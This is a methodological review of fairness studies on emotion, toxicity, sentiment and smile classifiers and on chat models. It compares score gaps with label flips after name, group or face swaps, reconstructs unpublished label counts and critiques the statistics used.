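Kadan and colleagues write that score-based measures "mostly" identify bias. This is true of their summary by classifier. Every classifier shows some significant score difference for gender, race and religion, while only T5 has a low ratio for gender and only BERT has one for race. But fewer than half of the individual results are significant, and for religion the labels indicate bias more often than the scores do.

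Their explanation is that the score differences were too small to change the label. This fits the template sentences, where the differences average about 0.02 and the margins are probably wide. All 26 low ratios come from CSP, where the differences are larger and the classifier often has to choose an emotion for a sentence that expresses none. For example, "Tom expertly repaired the tractor and began plowing the field" was labeled joy, and the version with "Susan" was labeled sadness. Kadan and colleagues credit the realistic sentences in CSP with revealing the bias. Narrow margins could have the same effect, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

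The label ratio has to show a relative difference of more than 20%, however many pairs there are, while the t-test on scores has no minimum difference and can detect a gap of 0.01 with hundreds of pairs. If scores also had to differ by at least 0.20 on average, none of the 176 results would count as bias, because the largest average gap is 0.183. A fairer comparison would apply a significance test to both labels and scores, using McNemar's test for the labels. That test requires the number of flips in each direction, which the article doesn't give.

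### Low ratios that rest on a few sentences

For joy, BERT's predicted labels give a ratio of 0.637 between Christian and Jewish sentences, far below the cut-off. The average gap in predicted scores is only 0.031 and is not statistically significant (t-test, p = 0.425). These results are usually read as showing bias in the labels but not in the scores.

The article doesn't say how many sentences this ratio represents, but arithmetic can recover the number. Each religious group has 104 sentences, and each sentence gets exactly one label, so a group's four label counts must be whole numbers that add up to 104. BERT's three ratios for joy are 0.455, 0.637 and 0.713, which are very close to 5/11, 7/11 and 5/7. Working through the other emotions in the same way gives a full set of counts for each classifier:

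| Classifier | Group | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Christian | 24 | 54 | 11 | 15 |
| | Muslim | 26 | 63 | 5 | 10 |
| | Jewish | 26 | 61 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-2 | Christian | 15 | 68 | 6 | 15 |
| | Muslim | 9 | 77 | 11 | 7 |
| | Jewish | 13 | 67 | 10 | 14 |
| XLNet | Christian | 33 | 34 | 7 | 30 |
| | Muslim | 40 | 42 | 6 | 16 |
| | Jewish | 38 | 34 | 7 | 25 |
| T5 | Christian | 31 | 47 | 8 | 18 |
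| | Muslim | 30 | 60 | 5 | 9 |
| | Jewish | 38 | 43 | 3 | 20 |

These counts are reconstructed, not published. They reproduce all 48 published ratios for religion to within 0.002, and 39 of them to the last digit. Only the classifiers' own predictions could confirm the counts, and those predictions will be released, according to the article. The project page of Kadan and colleagues links to a repository.

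BERT's ratio of 0.637 is therefore probably 7 joy labels for Jewish sentences against 11 for Christian ones. For the totals to differ by four, at least four sentences must gain or lose the joy label when "Christian" becomes "Jewish". McNemar's test gives its lowest possible p-value, 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, if exactly four sentences change and all of them lose the label. Further changes that cancel out would raise the p-value, so this difference can't be statistically significant, whatever the individual labels were. For Christian and Muslim sentences, with 11 and 5 joy labels, the lowest possible p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031.

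If two counts differ by $D$, the p-value can't be lower than $2\times 0.5^{D}$, so a result below 0.05 requires a difference of at least six labels. Of the 21 low ratios for religion, 10 come from differences of five labels or fewer. One of the 10 is BERT's ratio of 0.713 for joy in Muslim and Jewish sentences, which comes from 5 labels against 7.

The counts also show that a larger difference can pass the ratio test while a smaller one fails. BERT gave the label fear to 63 Muslim sentences and 54 Christian ones. This difference of nine labels passes with a ratio of 0.857, while the difference of six joy labels fails with a ratio of 0.455, because fear was a much more common label. All four classifiers gave the label fear to Muslim sentences more often than to those of any other group. They gave it to 8 to 13 more Muslim sentences than Christian ones, but the ratio between those two groups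 fell below 0.80 only in T5. The agreement is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than four independent studies would be because the classifiers share their test sentences and training tweets.

Labels can also flip when the ratio is 1. BERT labeled 26 Muslim sentences and 26 Jewish sentences as anger. These could be versions of the same 26 sentences, with no flips, or of 52 different sentences, with 52 flips. The ratio is 1.000 either way, but the average score gap for this comparison is 0.100 (p = 0.0002).

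One of the published ratios for T5 on BITS must be wrong. For fear, the table gives a ratio of 1.000 between men and women and 1.000 between women and non-binary people, so the ratio between men and non-binary people should also be 1.000. The table gives 0.897, which is also the ratio for anger in the same column, so this looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect any verdict because 0.897 is still above the cut-off.

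### What the score gap leaves out

The formula for the gap compares the highest score of each sentence, whichever emotion it belongs to, so a change from 0.95 joy to 0.95 fear would count as perfect agreement. Although the t-test for Christian and Jewish joy seems to show that BERT's scores were nearly equal while its labels differed, it therefore doesn't establish that the joy scores were close.

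It is also unclear which pairs each average includes. The tables give a separate gap for each emotion, but the formula doesn't mention emotions. T5's results for joy help to narrow this down:

| Comparison | Ratio | Average gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and Muslim | 0.624 | 0.183 | 0.122 |
| Christian and Jewish | 0.375 | 0.001 | 0.468 |
| Muslim and Jewish | 0.600 | 0.075 | 0.423 |

Unless one of the figures is a misprint, each of the three averages must cover a different selection of pairs. If all three covered the same 104 sets of sentences, the average difference between the Christian and Muslim versions could be at most 0.001 + 0.075 = 0.076, because in each set that difference can't exceed the sum of the other two. The average is 0.183.

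The averages may include only pairs in which both sentences got the label in question. T5 labeled only three Jewish sentences as joy, so its Christian and Jewish average for joy would then cover at most three pairs, and a t-test on so few pairs is unlikely to detect a difference. Pairs in which only one sentence was labeled joy would also be left out, which would explain how a ratio of 0.375 can occur alongside a gap of 0.001. The article doesn't confirm that the averages were calculated this way.

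Under either reading, a low ratio with a small score gap does not prove that labels can differ while the underlying scores stay the same. Testing that would require the scores for all four emotions in all 104 pairs, regardless of the labels.

### The average confidence score is lopsided

The average confidence score should be zero when neither group is favored, but its formula treats the two groups differently. For example, suppose the first group scores 0.5 and the second 1.0 on one pair of sentences, and the scores are reversed on another pair. The first pair contributes 1 − 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 and the second contributes 1 − 1.0/0.5 = −1. Their average is −0.25, which would mean that the first group gets higher scores, although both groups have the same two scores.

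The reason is that division has no symmetrical limits. With four emotions, the highest score lies between 0.25 and 1, so a single pair can contribute as little as −3 but no more than 0.75. For any two mirrored pairs with a score ratio of $r$, the average is

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\left(r+\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

This is zero if $r$ is 1 and negative otherwise. Random variation in the scores therefore pushes the measure towards the first group. In most comparisons in these tables, that group is men, European Americans or Christians. Of the 176 published values, 113 are negative.

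This tilt is small when the paired scores are close. Mirrored scores of 0.90 and 0.92 average −0.0002, so it hardly matters for EEC, but mirrored scores of 0.5 and 0.8 average −0.11. Gaps are larger in CSP, so part of a negative value there may come from the formula. The most extreme value in the tables is −0.320, for T5's joy scores on Christian and Muslim sentences, and the t-test for that comparison isn't significant. Averaging the logarithm of $b_i/a_i$ would avoid the tilt because mirrored pairs would cancel exactly.

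### Which results survive

If none of the classifiers were biased, 176 tests at a level of 0.05 would still produce about nine significant results. The actual number is 77, so chance can't account for most of them. But Kadan and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests, and the many p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 are hard to trust individually. The Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.05/176, or about 0.00028. Twenty results pass, and the sign of the average confidence score shows which group had the higher scores:

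| Pairs | Higher score | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, EEC | Sadness for men | BERT, GPT-2, T5 |
| | Anger for women | GPT-2, XLNet |
| | Anger for men | T5 |
| | Fear for women | BERT |
| Race, EEC | Fear for European Americans | BERT, T5 |
| | Anger for African Americans | GPT-2 |
| Race, CSP | Fear for European Americans | BERT, T5 |
| | Sadness for African Americans | BERT, XLNet |
| | Joy for European Americans | GPT-2 |
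| | Anger for African Americans | T5 |
| Religion, CSP | Fear for Muslims (compared with Jews) | GPT-2, T5 |
| | Fear for Muslims (compared with Christians) | GPT-2 |
| | Anger for Muslims (compared with Jews) | BERT |

In 17 of these 20 results, the parity ratio is at least 0.80, which supports the main finding that a consistent difference in scores often leaves the label rates nearly equal. In the other three, both the labels and the scores indicate bias. These are BERT's results for fear and sadness in the CSP race pairs and T5's result for fear in Muslim and Jewish sentences.

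The low label ratios have much weaker statistical support. With the same correction, a difference would have to be at least 13 labels to be significant under McNemar's test. Of the 21 low ratios for religion, only three could reach that even in the best case: XLNet's ratio for sadness between Christian and Muslim sentences, and T5's ratios for fear between Muslim sentences and each of the other two groups.

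Even the smallest p-values need some caution, because the t-test treats every pair as independent, while the EEC gender pairs reuse the same ten swaps. If the classifier favored men in all ten swaps, and each swap counted only once, the probability of such agreement by chance would be about 0.002. That is still fairly strong evidence, but much weaker than a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻²⁹ suggests.

Some published examples suggest how much the choice of phrase can affect scores. The fear score for "My woman friend made me feel alarmed" was 0.750, and with "girl friend" it was 0.616. This gap of 0.134 between two phrases for women is larger than the gap between "man friend" and "woman friend" (0.056) or between "boy friend" and "girl friend" (0.046), and those two gaps go in opposite directions. Kadan and colleagues don't say which classifier produced each example, so the comparison is valid only if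 the same one produced all four scores. They also don't report a baseline for how much scores differ between phrases for the same group.

The same sentence scored 0.883 with "non-binary friend" and 0.940 with "queer friend", both higher than with any of the four phrases for men and women. But none of the BITS results for non-binary people is statistically significant after the correction. With only 120 sentences per group, the lack of significant results is weak evidence that the classifiers treat the groups equally.

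Kadan and colleagues also conclude that religion shows more bias than gender or race. But they tested religion only on CSP, which produces larger gaps for every group. Within CSP, the average gap is 0.087 for religion, 0.081 for race and 0.067 for gender. The scores differ significantly in 11 of 16 results for race and in 17 of 48 for religion. Religion has more low ratios, but this may be largely because its set of sentences is small, so a few labels can move a ratio below 0.80.

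Their ranking of the classifiers is better supported, at least at the two ends. XLNet has the fewest low ratios (2) and T5 the most (10), with GPT-2 (6) and BERT (8) in between. Before the correction, XLNet has 18 significant score differences, slightly more than GPT-2's 16, but only two of XLNet's remain significant afterward, compared with six for each of the other classifiers. The order could still change if each model were trained several times.

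The directions of bias are less consistent than explanations based on stereotypes suggest. Kadan and colleagues link higher anger scores for African Americans to the stereotype of the "angry Black" person, and higher fear scores for European Americans to white Americans' fear of crime. But in the 2018 study, most systems gave African American names higher fear scores on the same corpus. Those scores were predicted strengths, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do show how easily researchers can find a stereotype to explain either direction after seeing the result.

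### The link to the training texts

Kadan and colleagues looked for a source of the bias in the models' training texts. They searched samples for sentences containing both an emotion word and a word linked to a social group, then calculated how the emotions were distributed within each group. In their sample of WebText, the collection of web pages behind GPT-2, fear made up 36% of the emotion matches for Muslims, 28% for Jews and 17% for Christians. This agrees with GPT-2's higher fear scores for Muslims.

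The preprint's word lists limit what this comparison can show. The Muslim list includes "jihad", "ISIS", "Taliban" and "Osama", while the Christian list includes "Christmas", "carols" and "Santa". The count therefore partly compares news about terrorism with texts about a holiday. A language model may still learn from such texts, but the count doesn't show that they describe ordinary Muslims and Christians with different emotions.

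Some groups also have very few matches in the training tweets. For Jews, 75% of the matches were for fear and 25% for joy, with none for anger or sadness. Three sentences about fear and one about joy would be enough to produce these percentages.

The pattern doesn't extend to every emotion either. In the WebText sample, joy made up 48% of the matches for Christians and 25% for Muslims. According to the reconstructed counts, GPT-2 labeled 6 Christian sentences joy and 11 Muslim ones, the reverse of what we would expect if it had copied this imbalance. Kadan and colleagues present the link only as a hint. A stronger test would be to train the same model on two versions of the tweets, one with the imbalance removed, and compare the score gaps.

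## Names and faces swapped in real comments and images

Kadan and colleagues used sentences that researchers or crowd workers had written for bias tests. Real comments are closer to what a detector processes in everyday use, but it is harder to control the effects of swapping names in them. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) put different people's names into real comments and measured how much the scores and labels changed. They tested a toxicity model and a sentiment model, not an emotion detector, but thresholds turn toxicity scores into labels just as they do emotion scores.

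### Public figures' names in 4,000 comments

Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: politicians' Facebook posts, other public figures' Facebook posts, Reddit, and the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". The researchers replaced one pronoun per comment with the names of controversial people, chosen by how often people edit their Wikipedia pages.

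The toxicity model gives a comment a score from 0 to 1 for the class "toxic". It scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence at 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. A threshold of 0.75 would label two of these sentences toxic, and a threshold of 0.5 all four. The sentiment model, whose scores run from −1 to +1, gave its most negative score to the sentence about Rihanna, which had the lowest toxicity score.

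Since each comment has many versions, a single score gap can't describe the result. Prabhakaran and colleagues used two measures of spread:

- the score deviation, which is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over the comments
- the score range, which is a comment's highest score minus its lowest, averaged in the same way

For the four "I hate" sentences, the deviation is about 0.08 and the range is 0.21. The full results are smaller for toxicity:

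| Source | Toxicity deviation | Sentiment deviation | Toxicity range | Sentiment range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.360 |
| Facebook, public figures | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.420 |
| Reddit | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.107 | 0.376 |
| Fitocracy | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.364 |

The range depends only on the two most extreme names, so adding names can widen it but never narrow it. Ranges from tests with different numbers of names are therefore not comparable.

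Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names than the other model. But its scale is twice as long, and if we halve its figures to match, it is only 1.6 to 1.8 times as sensitive.

They also calculated the average signed change in score for each name compared with the original pronoun. On Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names of politicians and actors tended to get higher scores than names of musicians and athletes.

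### Label distance

To measure changes in labels, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared two sets of comments for each name. Let $A$ be the comments that the model labels toxic with the original pronoun, and $B$ the comments that it labels toxic with the name. Then

$$\text{label distance} = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This measure is the number of label flips divided by the number of comments labeled toxic in at least one version. It differs from the flip rate mainly in excluding comments labeled non-toxic in both versions. The published figure is the average over all names.

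Suppose the model labels 50 of 1,000 comments toxic. After a swap, 5 of them lose the label and 5 others gain it. The flip rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The label distance is 10 out of the 55 comments labeled toxic in at least one version, or 0.18. If the model had labeled 500 comments toxic, and 5 had lost the label and 5 others had gained it, the flip rate would still be 1%, but the label distance would be 10/505, or 0.02.

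For the toxicity model, the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues read this as roughly the share of toxic comments, not of all comments, that could change their label, but this reading can overstate the share. If 25 of 100 toxic comments lose the label and 25 other comments gain it, the distance is 50/125 = 0.40, although only a quarter of the toxic comments lost the label. With equal numbers of gains and losses, a distance of 0.10 means that about 5 in 100 lose it.

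A deviation of 0.022 can therefore occur alongside a label distance of 0.40, because the deviation averages over all comments, while the label distance excludes most comments whose scores never come near the threshold.

### Why flips stayed common at high thresholds

Names had less effect on comments that were already toxic. The correlation between a comment's original toxicity score and the average size of the shift in its score was −0.48. A toxic comment may contain insults or threats that determine the score whatever the name is, whereas a mild comment gives the model less other evidence.

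The label distance was also high at high thresholds, even though scores there tend to move less, which should lead to fewer flips. One reason is that the correlation is only moderate. A linear relationship with the original score explains about 23% of the variation in the size of the shift, so some highly toxic comments may still move a lot.

The other reason is the denominator. The number of flips depends on the size of the shifts and on the density of scores near the threshold, but the label distance also depends on how many comments score above it. The following figures are made up, and they assume that equal numbers of comments gain and lose the label:

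| Threshold | Typical shift | Density at the threshold | Comments that flip | Comments above the threshold | Label distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 2.0% | 30% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.10 |

At the higher threshold, the shifts are half as large and a tenth as many comments flip, but the label distance is greater. When few comments score above the threshold, many of them are only just above it, so a small shift can remove the label from a large share of them.

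A later study, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in five commercial moderation services. It replaced words for minority groups with words for majority groups in real social media posts, which gave 9,190 pairs. The score gaps were generally larger in posts without hate speech than in hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the upper limit of the scale, because the group word can add little to a score that other words have already pushed close to 1.

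The upper limit probably doesn't fully explain the correlation of −0.48, because softmax compresses differences near 0 as well as near 1. If most comments had scores below 0.5, this compression alone would make the shifts larger for comments with higher scores. The correlation was negative, so either many comments scored in the upper half of the scale or the names really mattered more in mild comments.

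### Beards, makeup and smiles

Scores and decisions can be compared in the same way for pictures. In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier they had trained on photos of celebrities. It estimates the probability that a face is smiling and reports a smile if the probability is at least 0.5.

Denton and colleagues trained an image generator on the photos instead of editing them directly. The generator turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture of a face. By comparing the numbers for faces with and without a goatee, for example, they found how to shift the numbers to add a goatee. They then generated each face before and after the shift and compared the classifier's outputs.

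| Change to the face | Not smiling to smiling | Smiling to not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Each percentage is a share of the faces that started with that label. If half of the faces were originally classified as smiling, adding a goatee would change the label of about 6.7% of all faces and lower the share of reported smiles by about 5.8 percentage points. Most of the changes are from smiling to not smiling, which random instability wouldn't explain.

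The scores changed more gradually than the labels. When Denton and colleagues moved the faces step by step in one direction, the average probability of a smile changed roughly in proportion to the distance. A face's label switches only if its probability crosses 0.5.

The generator sometimes changed more than one feature. Adding makeup sometimes also changed hair length or removed a beard, because these features often occur together in the celebrity photos. The makeup result therefore shows a reaction to a group of features that people associate with femininity, not necessarily to makeup alone. Giving a face high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth. Denton and colleagues discount that result because a smile classifier should react to the shape of the mouth.

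In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a newer image editor to change features such as facial hair and jawline in real photos, so that each person looked like the other sex. Five annotators reviewed each edit, and at least three judged it correct for only 144 of the 632 pairs in the smile test. A standard smile classifier gave different labels to the two photos in 18.06% of those 144 pairs.

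Even this figure may include real changes in expression. A second group of annotators found that hair color and smiles stayed the same in 93.75% of cases. This is an average over three attributes (blond hair, gray hair and smiling), so the smile could have changed in between 0% and almost 19% of the pairs. Separate figures for each attribute would show how many of the flips were mistakes by the classifier.

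### Swaps that should change the answer

Prabhakaran and colleagues point out the same problem in text. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should have very different sentiment scores because the sentiment depends on the name. A model that scored both sentences alike would pass the paired test but measure sentiment incorrectly.

In a paired test, a changed label shows bias only if both versions of the comment should get the same label. That is a safe assumption for "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Taylor Swift" because the hatred is equally clear in both. It is much weaker for "I would vote for him again" when "him" is replaced with a dictator's name, since many readers would find that version offensive.

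Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that trends across a collection of comments still reveal systematic bias, even if swapping names legitimately changes the toxicity of some comments. Averaging helps only when these legitimate effects go in different directions. If praise for a notorious person reads as offensive in many comments, that person's name should raise the average toxicity score. Choosing controversial people makes this more likely, but it also makes effects easier to detect. The test is therefore better at showing that a model reacts to names than at showing how much of the reaction is unjustified. Asking people to rate both versions of a sample of comments would help separate justified reactions from unjustified ones.

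Words for groups can raise the same question. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on hate speech templates that mention one of seven groups. One model tended to treat hostility towards immigrants as political discourse, including the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country." Because immigration is a political issue in a way that being a woman is not, readers could disagree about whether this sentence is as hateful as the version about women. The test suite defines both as hateful. No such doubt applies to "Women are just so sickening", which the same model did not label hateful, although it labelled the same sentence hateful for every other group.

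A swap can also change several social facts at once. For *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 Reddit posts about personal conflicts with each combination of genders and asked four language models whether the writer was to blame. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university. Three of the four models excused him when the partner was his boyfriend and blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend. But this swap changes both the partner's gender and whether the couple is same-sex, so we can't tell from this pair alone which difference mattered.

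### Flips that come from noise

Even if a swap keeps the meaning, the label may change for reasons unrelated to the group. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 language models short invented cases on topics such as hiring and loans. Swapping names or other demographic details changed an average of 2.2% of decisions, while trivial edits, such as changing punctuation or replacing "significant" with "substantial", changed about 5%.

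A few flips after a name swap are weak evidence of bias unless they exceed a suitable baseline or mostly favor one group. The models could still be biased, since a synonym may affect a decision more than a name does, and the 2.2% could all favor the same group.

In the Reddit study, changing a person's gender changed between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the unchanged posts five times. About 95% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answers matched its majority verdict for the same post. If one of the five answers differs from the majority, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of answers disagree, and if two differ, 6 of the 10 do. An average agreement of 95% therefore means that two runs on the same post disagree 7.5% to 10% of the time. Gender swaps changed 6.3% of this model's verdicts, so random variation between runs could alone produce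 that many changes if both tests used the same settings.

The direction of the flips is much better evidence of gender bias. Noise should favor men and women about equally, but 64% to 73% of each model's flips favored women, and each model had more than 2,300 flips. For DeepSeek, 1,820 flips favored women and 1,039 favored men, a net difference of 1.7% of all comparisons. Treating DeepSeek's entire 6.3% flip rate as gender bias would greatly overstate that bias.

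DeepSeek labeled the writer "to blame" in only about 4% of cases. If this rate applies to all versions of the posts, the highest possible flip rate is about 8%, and the 6.3% flip rate is close to it. The label distance for "to blame" would then be about 0.88, so in most pairs where the model used this label, it used it for only one version.

### Scores and labels in later studies

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, compared changes in scores and labels on real tweets. They collected 8,891 tweets and replaced people's names with common names from different countries, making 50 random versions of each tweet for each country. They tested popular public classifiers for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language.

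With Moroccan names, the emotion classifier assigned the label anger 60.3% more often than with the original names, and optimism 33.2% less often. With British names, anger increased by only 2.7%. These percentages are relative to each label's original count, so they don't directly show how many tweets changed labels. Each tweet gets exactly one of four labels, so the gains and losses in tweet counts must cancel out. The published results for all 15 countries meet this condition, apart from rounding, if the original labels were about 61% joy, 18% anger, 11% sadness and 10% optimism.

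On this reconstruction, Moroccan names moved a net 11% or so of all tweets into anger, so at least that share must have changed label. For British names, the minimum is only about 1.3%. The true rates may be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Barriere and Cifuentes don't report the average emotion scores alongside these counts.

For sentiment they report both. Their score measure is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", and its changes appear to be in percentage points. The same kind of reconstruction gives the change in the share of positive labels minus the share of negative ones:

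| Names from | Change in average score | Change in labels |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −1.4 | −2.7 |
| India | −2.7 | −3.1 |
| Spain | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Morocco | −2.0 | −2.7 |

In all 15 countries, the labels changed about 1.2 to 2 times as much as the scores, probably because many tweets were near the boundaries between labels. But even British and American names made the tweets more negative on average, so part of the change comes from replacing the original names, whatever country the new names come from. Barriere and Cifuentes suggest that random names make the tweets slightly unnatural. Comparing countries with each other avoids some of this problem, but the two measures then give different results. Indian names lowered the average score more than Spanish names did, while Spanish names had the larger effect on the labels.

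Most newer studies of natural text report only one of the two measures. Hartmann and colleagues compare scores, while Sharma and colleagues count label flips. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, measured both on 3,000 real customer service transcripts. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer, and changed details such as the agent's name, religion or past performance. Another language model checked that each new version kept the original meaning.

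The average flip rate was between 5.4% and 13.0%, depending on the model, and the scores shifted as well. These averages cover 13 kinds of change, including the agent's politeness and earlier ratings, so they don't measure only bias against social groups. One of the scores, confidence, can also stay the same when the answer flips. Each model rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues averaged the absolute differences. If a model answers "yes" with a confidence of 90 for one name and "no" with a confidence of 90 for another, the difference is zero although the answer flipped. Comparing the confidence in "yes" both times would give 90 and 10, if the model's confidence in the two answers adds up to 100.

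The newer studies support parts of the 2019 result. Score gaps again tended to be smaller in text that was already hateful, and swaps in real text again changed a noticeable share of labels. None of the studies shows how far the scores moved in the pairs whose labels changed, which would require publishing both scores and both labels for every pair.

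## Chat models that answer with an emotion word

Chat models can detect emotions, but they usually reply with a word and no score. If a researcher asks how a woman feels after an argument, the model may just answer "sadness". It does compute scores internally. At each step, it produces a raw output for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities. Most bias studies use greedy decoding, or temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token. This is argmax over tens of thousands of tokens, so a preference of 0.51 to 0.49 can produce the same reply every time.

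Researchers who see only the replies can count labels and flips, but they can't tell how close the model came to giving a different reply. To find out, they can read the token probabilities, ask the same question many times or ask the model for a number.

### Three ways to recover a score

The probability of an emotion word is how likely the model is to write that word in answer to a given prompt. Researchers can read it if the model is open or the company running the model shares the probabilities. Like a classifier's softmax scores, this probability doesn't measure the strength of an emotion.

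Words made up of several tokens complicate the calculation. Suppose a model has a single token for "fear" but splits "sadness" into "sad" and "ness":

| Word | First token | Second token | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.40 | none | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sadness | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The product is the probability that the model writes the whole word. Each extra token can only lower it, which puts longer words at a disadvantage. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), which presents a tool for visualizing bias, therefore uses the geometric mean (for two tokens, the square root of the product). In this example, fear has the higher product but sadness has the higher geometric mean, so the label depends on the formula.

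Single-letter answers, such as A for anger and B for fear, avoid this problem. But models tend to favor some answer tokens whatever the question, a preference that *RBCorr* (2026) tries to measure and correct. If this preference adds the same amount to A's raw output for both sentences in a pair, it cancels out when researchers compare the raw outputs. It still changes A's margin, so it can change the number of label flips.

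Token probabilities can also mislead if a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once it has written "so she must be sad", the word "sadness" may have a probability close to 1, even if another run would have ended in "anger". *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) cautions more generally that measures based on probabilities may not represent how a model behaves in use.

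Asking the same question many times at a temperature above zero also captures variation in the reasoning. The share of "sadness" replies estimates the probability of that answer at the chosen temperature, so results from different temperatures are not directly comparable.

This method needs many replies. If the true probability of a label is 0.5, its share in 10 replies has a standard error of 0.16. Detecting a gap of 0.02 in a single pair would take about 5,000 replies per sentence, although averaging over many pairs reduces the number needed for each one. Repetition also reveals little when a model is nearly certain. If "sadness" has a probability of 0.97, all ten replies will be "sadness" about 74% of the time, which looks the same as a probability of 0.999. Such near-certainty may be common in sentiment analysis. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tried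 several prompts and temperatures on five older chat models and found that neither had much effect on the labels.

The third method is to ask the model for a number, such as how angry someone is on a scale from 0 to 100. Only this method includes a question about the strength of the emotion, but the number isn't the score that produced the emotion word. The model picks the number in reply to a different question, from a set of options, just as it picks a label.

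In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) compared ratings with decisions in a test of hiring bias. They gave five current models the same job applications under different names and asked for either a rating from 1 to 5 or a yes-or-no decision. On average, the models rated applications with names that suggest a Black applicant 0.047 points higher than those with names that suggest a White applicant, but shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the two results don't really conflict. Because the ratings were whole numbers, a one-point difference in one of every 21 pairs would be enough to produce the 0.047 gap.

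Changing the answer format can also change which model looks most biased. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used 360 questions from BBQ, a test that describes two people and asks, for example, which of them is bad at math. They asked three small models each question ten times per format, at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral 7B was the most biased when it had to choose from a list of answers and the least biased when it could answer freely, partly because free answers more often avoided naming either person. When the models rated their agreement with statements about the two people, the average bias on questions without enough information to answer was close to zero. But many individual ratings were extreme, and those that followed the stereotype canceled out those that went against it.

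### Anger for men, sadness for women

The best-known study of emotion words in chat models tested models that are now old. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) took 7,586 descriptions of events from ISEAR, a survey that asked people about times when they had felt one of seven emotions. They told five models (GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama 2) to answer as a man or as a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. With three wordings of the instruction, this produced 227,580 replies, of which 212,936 were usable.

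| Emotion | Replies as a man | Replies as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

The models could answer with any word, and the usable replies contained 471 different ones, so a switch between near-synonyms, such as anger and frustration, would count as a change of label. Such switches don't explain the result for anger, because both words were more common when the models answered as a man.

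Every event appeared with both genders, so the replies form pairs, but the main test compared only the totals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also report that 53% of the events labeled anger for a man got the same label for a woman. This figure may be simply the ratio of the two anger totals, because the total for women is also 53% of the total for men. If it does come from matched replies, about 6,200 anger replies for men became something else for women, while at most about 130 changed in the opposite direction.

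The models used greedy decoding, so even a very small preference would produce one-sided flips if it always favored the same gender. But Llama 2 70B replied "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, so about 80% of the anger replies it gave as a man must have changed. A very small preference could do that only if anger was almost tied with another emotion in most of those cases. Some close ties are likely with hundreds of possible words, but this many seem implausible. The preference was probably substantial in at least some of the models, and the token probabilities would show how large it was.

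It is less clear that the two replies should have been the same. One instruction was to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which encourages the model to treat gender as relevant. The result shows which stereotypes the models reproduce when told to answer as a man or a woman, but it doesn't show that they would assign a different emotion to the same message if a woman had written it.

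Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also checked whether the differences matched the emotions people had reported in the survey. Choosing from the survey's seven emotions, Llama 2 13B correctly labeled 93% of the anger events when answering as a man but only 49% when answering as a woman. As a woman, it correctly labeled 98% of the sadness events, but fewer than half of its sadness answers were correct. The model therefore exaggerated the link between women and sadness compared with the survey.

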